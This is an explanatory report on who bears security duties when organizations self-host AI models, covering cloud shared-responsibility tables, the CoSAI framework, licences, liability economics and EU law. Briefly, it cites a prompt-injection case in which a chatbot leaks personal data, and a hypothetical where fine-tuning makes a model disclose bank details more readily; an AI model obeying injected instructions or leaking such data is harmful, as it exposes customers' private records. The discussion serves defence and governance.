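# Who bears security responsibility when organizations self-host AI models

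## Self-hosting and the cloud rule for dividing security work

Self-hosting an AI model means running it on machines that the organization controls, either in its own building or rented from a cloud provider. The usual alternative is a managed service, where a provider runs the model on its own servers and customers send requests over a network. The choice affects cost, speed and privacy, and it determines who does most of the security work, such as locking the server room, updating the operating system, setting passwords and protecting the model file.

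A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the large files that store them can run and alter the model. To run it, a program called an inference server, such as vLLM or Ollama, loads the weights into memory, accepts requests and returns the model's answers. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download under a public licence, as Meta has done with Llama. Others license a proprietary model to a customer, who may run it locally but may not pass the weights on.

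A self-hosted model therefore involves several parties. The operator is the organization that runs it, the model developer is the company or group that trained it, and the tool maker is the company or open-source project that writes the inference server. Much of what needs protecting is ordinary software. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, describes a language-model system as a model surrounded by interfaces, databases and modules that process its input and output. Such a system has the weaknesses of common applications and some that are specific to language models.

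### Four hosting arrangements

An organization can use a model through the developer's own service, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It can use a cloud company's model platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many developers. It can rent machines from a cloud company and install an inference server and model weights on them. Or it can buy the hardware and install the same software on its own premises. The last two are self-hosting, regardless of who trained the model. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025) likewise puts a company's own model and somebody else's in the same category if the company runs them in its own environment.

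The table shows which party controls each layer.

| Layer | Developer's own service | Cloud company's model platform | Rented machines | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Cloud company | Cloud company | Operator |
| Hardware | Provider | Cloud company | Cloud company | Operator |
| Operating system | Provider | Cloud company | Operator | Operator |
| Inference server | Provider | Cloud company | Operator | Operator |
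| Weights | Provider | Cloud company | Operator | Operator |
| Application | Customer | Customer | Operator | Operator |
| Data | Customer | Customer | Operator | Operator |

The division is less tidy in practice. A model developer may rent its servers from a cloud company, and an operator may keep its hardware in a data centre owned by another company. A customer who buys a finished chat product also leaves the application's security to the provider. Customers of a managed service have only partial control of their data, because they decide what to send but the provider's machines process it.

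The model platform is the least obvious column because the company that trained the model does not run it. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate account for each model developer in each region, copies the developer's software into it, and operates the account itself. The developer has no access to the account, so it cannot read customers' prompts or the model's replies. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are now exceptions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want either model must first agree to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, unless AWS and Anthropic approve an exemption for their account. Anthropic may keep the shared data for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

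In the two right-hand columns, the operator controls the inference server and the weights but normally created neither. It can choose a version and change the settings, but when the code has a flaw, it usually waits for the tool maker to fix it.

### Why organizations self-host, and how many do

Most accounts list privacy first among the reasons to self-host. Sensitive records stay on machines the organization controls directly, which also makes it easier to comply with rules about which country data must stay in. Palo Alto Networks also cites shorter response times and potentially lower costs. Cisco reports that in a survey of 1,201 IT decision makers that the research firm Omdia conducted for it, on-premises machines came out ahead on cost, security and control for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for training on proprietary data. Cisco sells data centre equipment.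 Also, every respondent already had a custom-trained or fine-tuned model in use, so the sample leaves out the many firms that use a managed model unmodified.

Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) provides the broadest recent count. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, inventoried AI software across hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. At least 63% of organizations had self-hosted models and at least 81% used managed AI services, so a large share must have done both. Wiz's web summary gives a higher figure of 90% for self-hosted models, but the full text gives that number for self-hosted AI software of any kind. Wiz based its counts on traces in cloud configurations and treats them as lower bounds for the environments it saw, not as an estimate for the world. The counts cannot include models on an organization's own hardware.

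For that, there are only surveys. Deloitte questioned 515 business and technology leaders at large US companies in late 2025, and 64% had begun at least limited deployment of an on-premises "AI factory", meaning purpose-built computing for AI. The same leaders used closed models, which they reach over a network, more than any other type. In the Omdia survey, 60% had moved some AI work back on-premises, and 96% ran a mixture of cloud, on-premises and other sites, according to Cisco's *Where should AI live?*

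Some of this self-hosting is unintentional. Wiz found that at least 68% of organizations with self-hosted models had got some of them inside third-party software, and 18% had got them only that way. That 18% is about one in nine of all the organizations in the sample. Some of them may not know they run an inference server, in which case they will not be updating it.

### The cloud rule

Long before language models, cloud companies adopted the shared responsibility model, a table stating which security tasks fall to the provider and which to the customer. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the virtualization software that divides one physical machine among several customers. Customers protect what they put in the cloud.

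How much that leaves to the customer depends on the type of service. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, gave the three types their standard definitions for the US government's standards institute:

- Infrastructure as a service: the customer rents processing, storage and networks, and controls the operating system, the storage and every application, with perhaps some say over firewalls.
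- Platform as a service: the customer controls the applications it deploys and possibly some settings of the environment that hosts them.
- Software as a service: the customer uses the provider's application and controls at most a few settings of its own.

Responsibility for patching depends on the type of cloud service. A customer who rents a virtual machine from AWS must install security updates for the operating system and any software it has added. With a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS maintains the operating system and platform, while the customer manages its data, encryption options and access permissions. Microsoft lists data, endpoints (the devices people work on), accounts and access management as the customer's responsibility under every type of deployment.

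Model services fit these categories loosely. Mell and Grance define software as a service to include applications that customers reach through a program interface, and Palo Alto Networks classifies the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs this way. But Microsoft classifies its Azure OpenAI Service as a platform. Frameworks written for AI, including CoSAI's *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), try to resolve this ambiguity.

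The cloud rule for dividing security work needs hardly any adjustment for self-hosting on rented machines, because an inference server is one more application that the customer has installed. When an organization uses its own hardware, it has no cloud provider to share the work with. Microsoft tells customers that in an on-premises data centre, "you own the whole stack". That answer is correct but incomplete, because the rule was designed for two parties with a contract between them. It doesn't cover a tool maker whose software the operator downloaded for free, or a model developer who has never heard of the operator.

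Microsoft also uses the table to argue for handing security work to a cloud provider. It says organizations that run their own data centres probably leave some security duties unmet because they lack resources, and that giving some of the work to a provider frees staff for the rest. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells the service it recommends, and a list of duties doesn't show how often customers or providers neglect them.

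### Doing the task, answering for it, paying for the harm

"Responsible" can mean at least three things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Suppose a hospital runs a model on its own servers and pays a contractor to maintain them. The contractor does the task of installing updates. The hospital is accountable, because its management must be able to show that the updates were installed. If patient records leak through an old flaw, a court may find someone liable and order them to pay. The hospital, the contractor, both or neither could be liable.

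Cloud documents mostly address who does the security work. Microsoft says that security responsibilities for AI "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". Accountability does not always follow the work, however. Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2015) makes the customer accountable for identifying and labelling its data securely, whether or not it uses the cloud. A single safeguard can also require action from two parties. With Microsoft's identity service, the customer decides whether to switch on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and Microsoft has to make sure that it works.

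Liability follows neither of these reliably. Musser (2025) explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that US tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, does not generally make software developers pay for economic losses from bad code, so those losses stay with whoever suffers them. In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier complains that the network's owner bears the whole cost of insecure software, although the seller of the flawed program, whoever wrote the attack tool, and the attacker all contributed. He wants to split the cost rather than move all of it to the seller.

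### Four failures

Four failures illustrate these distinctions. Misconfiguration is an unsafe setting, such as an inference server that answers anyone on the internet without requiring a password. Late patching means running software with a publicly known flaw after a fix is available. The security company Orca's *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) reports that 81% of organizations running AI packages had at least one known vulnerability. Theft of weights gives the thief a working copy of the model and, if the operator fine-tuned it on private records, possibly some of those records. Fine-tuning drift is the often unintended loss of a model's original safety or security behaviour after further training.

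The first two are exposures, weaknesses that an attacker could use. They become incidents only when someone does.

### The cheapest preventer

Knowing who controls a layer does not settle who should have the duty to secure it. Under a test from law and economics, when more than one party could have prevented a harm, the duty should fall on the one that could have done so most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) was one of the first papers to state this test. *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig, 2013) illustrates it with a railway whose engines throw sparks into a hayfield. If moving the haystacks costs the farmer $1,000 and fitting spark arrestors costs the railway $100,000, the farmer is the cheaper preventer. If there are more than a hundred such farmers along the track, the railway is.

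Software also has one maker and many users. A tool maker can build a password requirement into an inference server once, whereas each operator would have to add it separately. Rosenzweig suspects that software makers can generally prevent problems more cheaply than users can, but he grants that nobody has the figures and that slower development of new software would also count as a cost. He was also thinking of ordinary consumers, who know far less about the code than its maker does. An operator with its own security staff is better placed than those consumers, and some tool makers are small open-source projects.

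The test works best when one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, state the condition formally. Let *x* and *y* be what two parties spend on care, and *l(x, y)* the loss to expect from accidents. Society does best by minimizing the total,

*l(x, y) + x + y*.

If the two kinds of care are perfect substitutes, total cost is lowest when one party takes all the care, and the test is used to determine which party that is. If they are complements, meaning each makes the other more effective, both parties should take care. A missing password is close to the first case. Late patching belongs to the second, because a patch protects nobody unless the tool maker writes it and the operator installs it. The duty then can't be assigned to a single party and has to be divided by step.

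Only the operator can guard model weights stored on its own disks, so it is the obvious party to prevent their theft, but with a licensed model much of the loss falls on the developer. Unless a contract or a court makes the operator bear some of that loss, it has reason to spend too little on guarding the weights. For fine-tuning drift, the answer depends on whether a developer can build a model that keeps its safety behaviour through later training, and at what price, both of which the test takes as given.

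Even when one party could prevent an accident most cheaply, the parties may not know which one it is. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when neither party can observe the other's costs, neither can predict whom a court would hold liable. Each party's care also lowers the expected liability of both, so each relies on the other and both take too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a tragedy of common safety. An operator and a tool maker who have never been in contact are in much the same position. The two scholars favour fining parties that break a set rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows, but they assume an ideal regulator free from capture by private interests.

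Rosenzweig also argues that it would be unjust to impose liability on internet providers without giving them the authority to act. This limit matters a good deal for open-weight models, because a developer that has published its weights cannot log in to a stranger's server and close the port.

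## What frameworks, contracts and suppliers' documents assign

Several organizations have extended the cloud rule to AI. The most detailed version discussed here is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. Following it is voluntary. Companies can use it to divide duties among their own departments and to draft contracts with suppliers. CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and the duty to repair harm to law and contract.

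### Five layers, eight roles and one accountable party

CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers:

- AI business and usage: the organization's policies, staff training and compliance with the rules of its industry.
- AI information: the data that goes into and comes out of the system, and who may see it.
- AI application: the program people use, with its connections to other software.
- AI platform: the serving of the model, fine-tuning and the computing behind both.
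- AI model provider: the training of the original model, its documentation and its supply chain.

CoSAI's central rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do or support the work. CoSAI wants to end the disputes that follow an incident, when the model developer blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application's programmers blame the model.

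CoSAI's main example is a chatbot that leaks personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. The model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting that weakness, and the cloud company for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and keeping the chatbot away from the personal data. The deploying organization is accountable for classifying that data and responding to the incident. One incident therefore has four accountable parties. The rule still holds because CoSAI divides the system into separate components, so its usefulness for self-hosting depends on where CoSAI draws the boundaries between them.

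CoSAI also defines eight roles. The right-hand column below applies them to self-hosting.

| Role | Main work | Who fills it under self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains, evaluates and tunes models | Model developer, and perhaps an operator that fine-tunes |
| Model serving | Runs the serving software, guards access to it, checks the weights at loading | Operator |
| Platform provider | Supplies computing, storage and access-control tools | Cloud company, or the operator's own infrastructure team |
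| Application developer | Builds the program around the model | Usually the operator |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Supplies software with which models plan and take actions | Outside supplier, if the operator uses agents |
| Data provider | Supplies data for training, testing or use | Operator, for its own records |
| System governance | Sets the rules and checks compliance | Operator |
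| System users | Follow the rules and report problems | Operator's staff or customers |

The operator fills most of the roles itself, so the framework is mainly a guide to dividing work among the operator's own infrastructure, application and compliance teams.

None of the eight roles fits the maker of an inference server. An agent framework is a different product, and the model-serving role belongs to whoever runs the server, not to whoever wrote it. CoSAI's detailed responsibility tables don't help, because they have columns for only five parties, none of which is model serving: the model developer, the cloud company, the agent supplier, the application developer, and the end user or organization. The tables also have no row for updates to the inference server, although late patching is one of the most common ways for a self-hosted system to become unsafe.

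### Reading the framework for self-hosting

CoSAI's summary matrix compares four types of service: finished applications, model platforms, agent platforms and rented infrastructure. It has no column for an organization's own hardware. An operator with its own data centre has to use the rented-infrastructure column, which leaves the most responsibility to the customer, and add the cloud company's responsibilities to its own. CoSAI's definitions allow this because they include internal infrastructure teams among platform providers.

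As printed, the rented-infrastructure column contradicts itself. For each of the five layers, the customer's cell reads "customer-owned" and the provider's cell reads "provider-managed". CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as full accountability for the customer, with no default controls from the provider, but "provider-managed" means that the provider owns and operates the layer. The provider's entry is the same for every layer in all four types of service, so it doesn't show how they differ.

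An appendix clears up most of the confusion about rented infrastructure. It makes the customer responsible for the operating system, software frameworks, model serving, monitoring and guardrails, which are filters and other limits on what goes into and comes out of a model. The cloud company is responsible for computing, storage, networking and keeping its customers isolated from one another. Each party is therefore responsible for what it supplies, as is usual in cloud computing. A reader who saw only the matrix could conclude that the cloud company manages the customer's inference server, even though the company may not know the server exists.

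Responsibility for fine-tuning is less clear. CoSAI's table for the platform layer makes the model developer accountable for "fine-tuning and customization", the application developer responsible for doing it, and the deploying organization a supporting party. That is reasonable when the model developer sells fine-tuning as a managed service, because it runs the training, can test the result and can refuse a job. CoSAI probably had managed services in mind, since it describes the layer as services that supply AI capabilities through APIs. But the table isn't limited to them, and the appendix on rented infrastructure gives the customer "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior".

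The two passages agree only if an operator that fine-tunes a model becomes a model provider. CoSAI's definition of a model provider leaves this unclear. It covers those who "tune" models, which would include the operator, but also mentions those who significantly modify models "for distribution", which would exclude an operator that uses the tuned model only internally.

The appendix's answer is better for open-weight models. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported in 2024 that developers who publish weights can no longer control or see what users do with them, or withdraw access. A developer cannot sensibly be held responsible for a training run it does not know about, but it can still answer for what it did before release, such as testing how easily fine-tuning weakens the model's safety behaviour and publishing the result.

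Guardrails raise a similar problem. One CoSAI table makes the model developer accountable for content filtering, and another assigns it the model's built-in guardrails under every type of service, including raw infrastructure. The appendix, however, says the customer must implement all guardrails. These assignments are consistent if the developer is responsible for the behaviour it trained into the model and the operator for the filters it puts around the model. But the operator's fine-tuning can weaken the trained behaviour, and CoSAI has no entry for a safeguard that one party built and another weakened.

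CoSAI also lists the evidence a customer should collect from suppliers. A model developer should provide model cards (short documents on a model's origin, test results and intended use), records of its training data, bias evaluations, the results of simulated attacks and a list of software components. A cloud company should provide an independent audit report and a summary of its penetration tests. Under the implementation plan, organizations write responsibility tables into their supplier contracts during the first month of a 90-day phase. This suits a company that pays its suppliers, but an operator that downloaded a model has no such contract to amend and can only prefer developers who have already published the documents.

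### The cloud companies' own divisions

Microsoft divides responsibilities into usage, application and platform layers. Its table in *AI security and Zero Trust* has a column for customers who bring their own model to rented infrastructure, which is self-hosting. These customers manage the security of their models, data and applications. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* also makes customers on rented infrastructure responsible for model selection, prompt engineering, fine-tuning and the application's safety systems.

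Microsoft assigns responsibility for fine-tuning the opposite way from CoSAI's platform table. Its division is easier to apply because it covers only two parties, Microsoft and the customer, but like the general cloud rule, it leaves out outside model developers and tool makers. For its own model platform, Microsoft describes model tuning as a shared responsibility in one passage and as the customer's in another.

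Managed and self-hosted models also differ in who provides filtering. Microsoft says an AI platform needs a safety system to catch harmful inputs and outputs, and it builds one into its managed services. Operators on rented machines have to build or buy their own, and Microsoft suggests its Azure AI Content Safety product. It recommends that customers start with finished applications such as Copilot and that only organizations with deep expertise build custom models. Microsoft's AI guidance doesn't cover on-premises deployments, though its general cloud table does.

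Google's list of duties for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform divides patching between Google and the customer. Google creates new versions of the platform's prebuilt virtual machines and containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) when it learns of vulnerabilities. The customer must either configure its services to use the latest version or upgrade by hand, so it can still be running an old version after Google has released a new one. Customers also control access to their own data and services and monitor their own applications. For those who build, train and deploy their own models, Google Cloud says only that they take on a large portion of the process and its responsibilities.

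When CoSAI published its framework, it noted that AWS had no AI responsibility table. AWS published an AI Security Framework that same month, but it sorts security measures by use case, layer and deployment stage, not by who must carry them out. According to the AWS framework, AWS's security services protect self-hosted models the same way as any other computing workload. The general cloud rule therefore applies, under which the customer also configures the firewall. AWS describes its managed AI services as secure by default, with features such as data isolation, content filtering and audit logging.

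Organizations that use a managed service still keep some responsibility, however. Under AWS's policy for its AI services, customers and their end users remain responsible for the decisions they make and the advice they give based on a model's output, and AWS tells them to evaluate that output for accuracy. An organization that lets a model decide on loans has this duty wherever the model runs.

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* instead classifies AI use by how much of the model an organization owns. Its five scopes, from least to most ownership, are using a public chatbot, using business software with AI features, building an application on someone else's model, fine-tuning a model, and training one from scratch. The server's location doesn't affect the scope, so two companies that build on the same unmodified model would be in the same scope even if one ran the server itself and the other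 used Amazon Bedrock. The matrix is therefore a poor guide to who installs updates, though it is useful for understanding what changes when an organization starts training on its own data.

### Guidance for those who deploy somebody else's model

Government guidance addresses self-hosting more directly. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers organizations that run externally developed AI on their own premises or in private clouds. The agencies assign nearly all the work to the deploying organization, which they say should harden the machines, verify the model files, secure exposed interfaces, install updates and keep the weights in isolated storage. The research institute RAND also recommends isolated storage for weights, along with regular vulnerability scans of the systems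 that manage them.

The agencies tell the deploying organization to require a threat model from the developer, describing who might attack the system and how. A ministry buying a licensed model can write that requirement into the purchase, but an organization using a model that anyone can download has nobody to require it from.

Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on enterprise use of open-weight models in October 2026. Scovetta (2026) announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a shared classification of risks, with evaluations and controls to manage them. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the paper groups 30 types of risk under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, bias, content, and interaction between people and AI.

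Microsoft and NVIDIA say open and closed models can share many of the same risks, and they don't argue that open-weight models are inherently riskier. The main difference, in their view, is who supplies the controls. A closed model frequently comes with guardrails and security monitoring that the provider runs, while an open-weight model often arrives as a set of files, so the operator may have to supply both. Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model's safety behaviour, so the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

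This fairly describes who can act, but both companies have an interest in it. They release open-weight models themselves, and leaving the controls to the enterprise also limits what people can ask of them as developers.

The paper's most specific advice is to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming where a model came from before testing what it does. Someone may have altered and repackaged the files between the developer's release and the operator's download. Tests may not reveal this because they show only how the model behaves on the inputs tested.

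Signatures are the usual remedy. NVIDIA computes a hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole bundle just before adding it to its public catalogue. Anyone who downloads the model can then use NVIDIA's public certificate to check that nothing has changed since it was signed. This splits the work between the publisher, who alone can sign the model, and the recipient, who alone can check the downloaded copy.

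If the developer never signed the model, the operator can't make up for the missing signature. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the model's integrity as an open risk, which at least alerts whoever approves the deployment. A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer published, but not that the signer trained the model well or honestly. Once an operator fine-tunes the model, the original signature no longer covers the changed weights, and the operator needs to sign its own version so its staff can detect later tampering.

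Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. Markovic reports this as a reason for operators to add their own safeguards. A model that has become unsafe can therefore still pass all of an organization's usual quality checks, such as whether it writes good summaries.

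### What licences and security policies disclaim

Frameworks describe what each party ought to do, but licences determine what an operator can demand, which for open-weight models is very little. Open-weight licences vary more than ordinary open-source licences. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, lists possible limits on commercial use, on the number of users and on using the model to develop a competing one. Some licences set easier terms for internal use than for use in a product for customers. An operator that fine-tunes a model should check that the licence permits this and what it requires of anyone who distributes the altered weights.

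The Apache License 2.0, which covers vLLM and many open-weight models, supplies the work "as is", without warranty, and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate to use. Contributors are not liable for damages unless the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing. An operator can therefore receive its model and its inference server from two unrelated parties under identical disclaimers. Ollama's MIT licence has the same effect.

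Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License (2024) disclaims warranties and liability, and also requires the operator to indemnify Meta. This means the operator must cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim against Meta that arises from the operator's use of the model. Suppose a hospital's Llama-based assistant reveals a patient's record and the patient sues both the hospital and Meta. If a court enforced the clause, the hospital would bear the cost of the claim against Meta as well as the claim against itself.

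Cooley notes that many hosted providers offer indemnities for output that infringes copyright or is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory, and that self-hosted open-weight models may lack them. Coverage also varies among hosted services, and AWS tells security chiefs to compare models partly on the indemnity that comes with each.

An organization's protection depends more on who hosts the model than on the model itself. Cooley points out that an organization that pays a company to run an open-weight model may get contractual protection, support and established security controls. If it runs the model itself, it takes on access control, maintenance, monitoring, content safeguards and vulnerability management, along with privacy and breach-notification duties that a provider's terms might otherwise help with.

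Licensed models fall in between. The operator signs a contract, which can include a warranty, a deadline for fixes or a rule about who pays after a theft. Making the operator pay would give it an incentive it otherwise lacks to guard the developer's weights.

The tool makers' security policies offer practical help but no guarantee. Both vLLM and Ollama invite people to report vulnerabilities privately, so that the maintainers can work on a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. In 2025 vLLM's security guide warned that traffic between machines in a deployment is insecure by default, and told operators to put those machines on an isolated network. Ollama's policy recommended updating regularly, securing access to hosted copies and watching for unusual activity. The cloud companies leave these same tasks to their customers. The maintainers write fixes, but the licence gives an operator no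 right to one by a particular date.

### An insurer's model, task by task

Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight model under the Apache licence and runs it with vLLM on machines rented from Microsoft. To have the model draft replies to claims letters, it fine-tunes the model on several years of those letters, which contain medical details and bank account numbers. The table applies the two sets of rules to the tasks involved. "By implication" means that Microsoft makes the customer responsible for model security without mentioning the particular task.

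| Task | CoSAI | Microsoft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the building and hardware | Cloud company | Cloud company | Agree |
| Update the operating system | Insurer | Insurer | Agree |
| Restrict access to the inference server | Insurer | Insurer | Agree |
| Write a fix for a flaw in vLLM | No party named | No party named | Gap in both |
| Install the fix | Insurer | Insurer | Agree |
| Sign the original weights | Model developer | No party named | Gap in Microsoft's division |
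| Check the downloaded weights | Insurer | Insurer, by implication | Agree |
| Guard the fine-tuned weights | Insurer | Insurer | Agree |
| Choose which letters to train on | Insurer | Insurer | Agree |
| Answer for the fine-tuning | Model developer in one table, insurer in the appendix | Insurer | Disagree |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Model developer in one table, insurer in the appendix | Insurer | Disagree |
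| Keep built-in safety behaviour intact | Unclear after fine-tuning | Insurer, by implication | Disagree |
| Disclose new flaws in the model | Model developer | No party named | Gap in Microsoft's division |
| Pay for harm | Left to law and contract | No party named | Gap in both |

Most of the agreement is about ordinary server work, where the cloud rule has been used for years. The insurer has nothing to gain from disputing who updates the operating system.

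The gap over vLLM matters more. If someone publishes a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server, the insurer can only shut the server down or restrict access to it until the vLLM project writes a fix. Both frameworks would still put the insurer in charge of the inference server. CoSAI could close this gap and keep its rule of one accountable party if it listed writing the patch and installing it as separate activities, much as Google does for its own images.

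The disagreement over fine-tuning could cause harm if the insurer's staff read only CoSAI's platform table. Suppose the original model usually refused to disclose bank details, and training on the claims letters made it refuse less often. The data scientists might assume that the developer had to keep the refusals working, but the developer doesn't know the insurer exists. The insurer chose the letters, ran the training and is the only party that can test the result before staff use it. It should take responsibility for the refusals, and both Microsoft and CoSAI's appendix would assign it that responsibility.

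AWS's matrix implies the task of classifying a fine-tuned model, though neither column states it. AWS advises that the model should carry the same classification as the most sensitive data in its training set, and that only people cleared for that level should be able to query it. This is because a model has no internal access control. A claims database can show one employee motor claims and another medical claims, but a model trained on both cannot reliably keep them apart. If the insurer guards its claims database closely but leaves the model file on a shared drive, a copy of the information remains unprotected.

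AWS recommends keeping personal data out of the training set. The insurer could replace names and account numbers before training, then have the application look up the customer's record when an employee asks for a draft. The application can limit the lookup to records the employee is allowed to see. Deletion is also easier, because the insurer can delete a database record when a customer is entitled to have personal data erased. AWS says the only fully effective way to remove data from a model is to take it out of the training set and train a new version.

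Moving the system to the insurer's own data centre would change only the top row of the table, where the insurer would replace the cloud company. Most other tasks would still be assigned to "insurer", which is too broad for a company with separate teams for servers, data science and claims. CoSAI's roles help here because they separate running the server from building the application and from setting the rules. The insurer would have to add a named owner for testing the model after each round of fine-tuning.

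## What the law assigns

CoSAI's framework is voluntary, and a contract binds only the parties that sign it. A statute can impose duties on an operator, a model developer and a tool maker even if they have no contract with one another. EU law assigns these duties by role. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI model or system and brings it to market or into use, from the deployer, who uses a system. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers of software and connected devices. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, regulates controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and the processors that handle it for them. An insurer that self-hosts a single model can hold several of these roles.

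| EU law | Who owes the main duties | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, with lighter duties for the deployer | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider of the model | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, with lighter duties for open-source stewards | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
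| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | To products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |
| GDPR | Controller and processor | Since 25 May 2018 |

In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to allow time for technical standards, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July.

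### When fine-tuning makes an operator a provider

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That much computing is typical for a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

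An operator that fine-tunes such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the operator can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without.

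Take the insurer that fine-tunes a model on claims letters. Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The insurer has 200,000 letters of about 500 tokens each and runs through them three times, which makes 300 million tokens. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the parameters times the tokens:

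- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³
- One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.44 × 10¹⁹

The threshold is about 17,000 times the insurer's training compute. To reach it, the insurer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. Even if the fallback threshold for ordinary models applied (3.3 × 10²² FLOP), it would be about 2,300 times the insurer's compute. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as forward-looking.

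The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of the security risk, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety behaviour. If the insurer's training made the model more likely to disclose bank details, the insurer would still not be the model's provider under this test, although Microsoft and CoSAI's appendix would both hold the insurer responsible for the change. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

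An operator that crosses the threshold would become a new provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the new provider has to document only its own changes and new training data, not the whole model. For an ordinary model, these obligations do not include a security duty. If the original model carries systemic risk, however, the new provider also takes on the cybersecurity duties for the largest models and must notify the Commission.

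An operator that keeps its modified model in-house might fall outside CoSAI's definition of a model provider but could still be subject to these rules. The Commission treats a model used only internally as placed on the market if the use is essential to serving outsiders or affects people's rights. Control of the weights is also an important factor in deciding who modified a model. A customer that fine-tunes through a managed service might argue that the service's provider made the change, but that argument would be much weaker for an operator that trains the weights on its own server.

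### High-risk systems and the largest models

Operators are more likely to become providers under the AI Act's rules on systems. A system is the complete application, including the model, and no compute threshold applies to it. Under the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company is a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name. An insurer that builds a tool to price health insurance would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system, even if it used an unmodified open-weight model. A tool that drafts replies to claims letters is probably not on the high-risk list.

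Providers must make high-risk systems resilient to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must defend against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs that trick the model, and attacks that extract confidential information. The Act sets no fixed list of controls, and the required measures depend on the circumstances and the risks.

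An organization that buys a finished high-risk system and runs it locally is normally a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and retain the logs it controls for at least six months. An organization becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Systems already in use before the new duties apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

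The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, covering the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, which should include the vLLM project. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. An operator that downloaded its model from a public website seems to need an agreement with a developer it has never contacted, and the Act provides no way to get one.

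Developers of the largest models have their own security duty. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and it requires their providers to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty suits a model that stays on the developer's servers. If the developer licenses the model to run in a customer's data centre, it no longer controls the infrastructure and would have to require the customer by contract to protect it. Protecting weights against theft has little purpose once anyone may download them.

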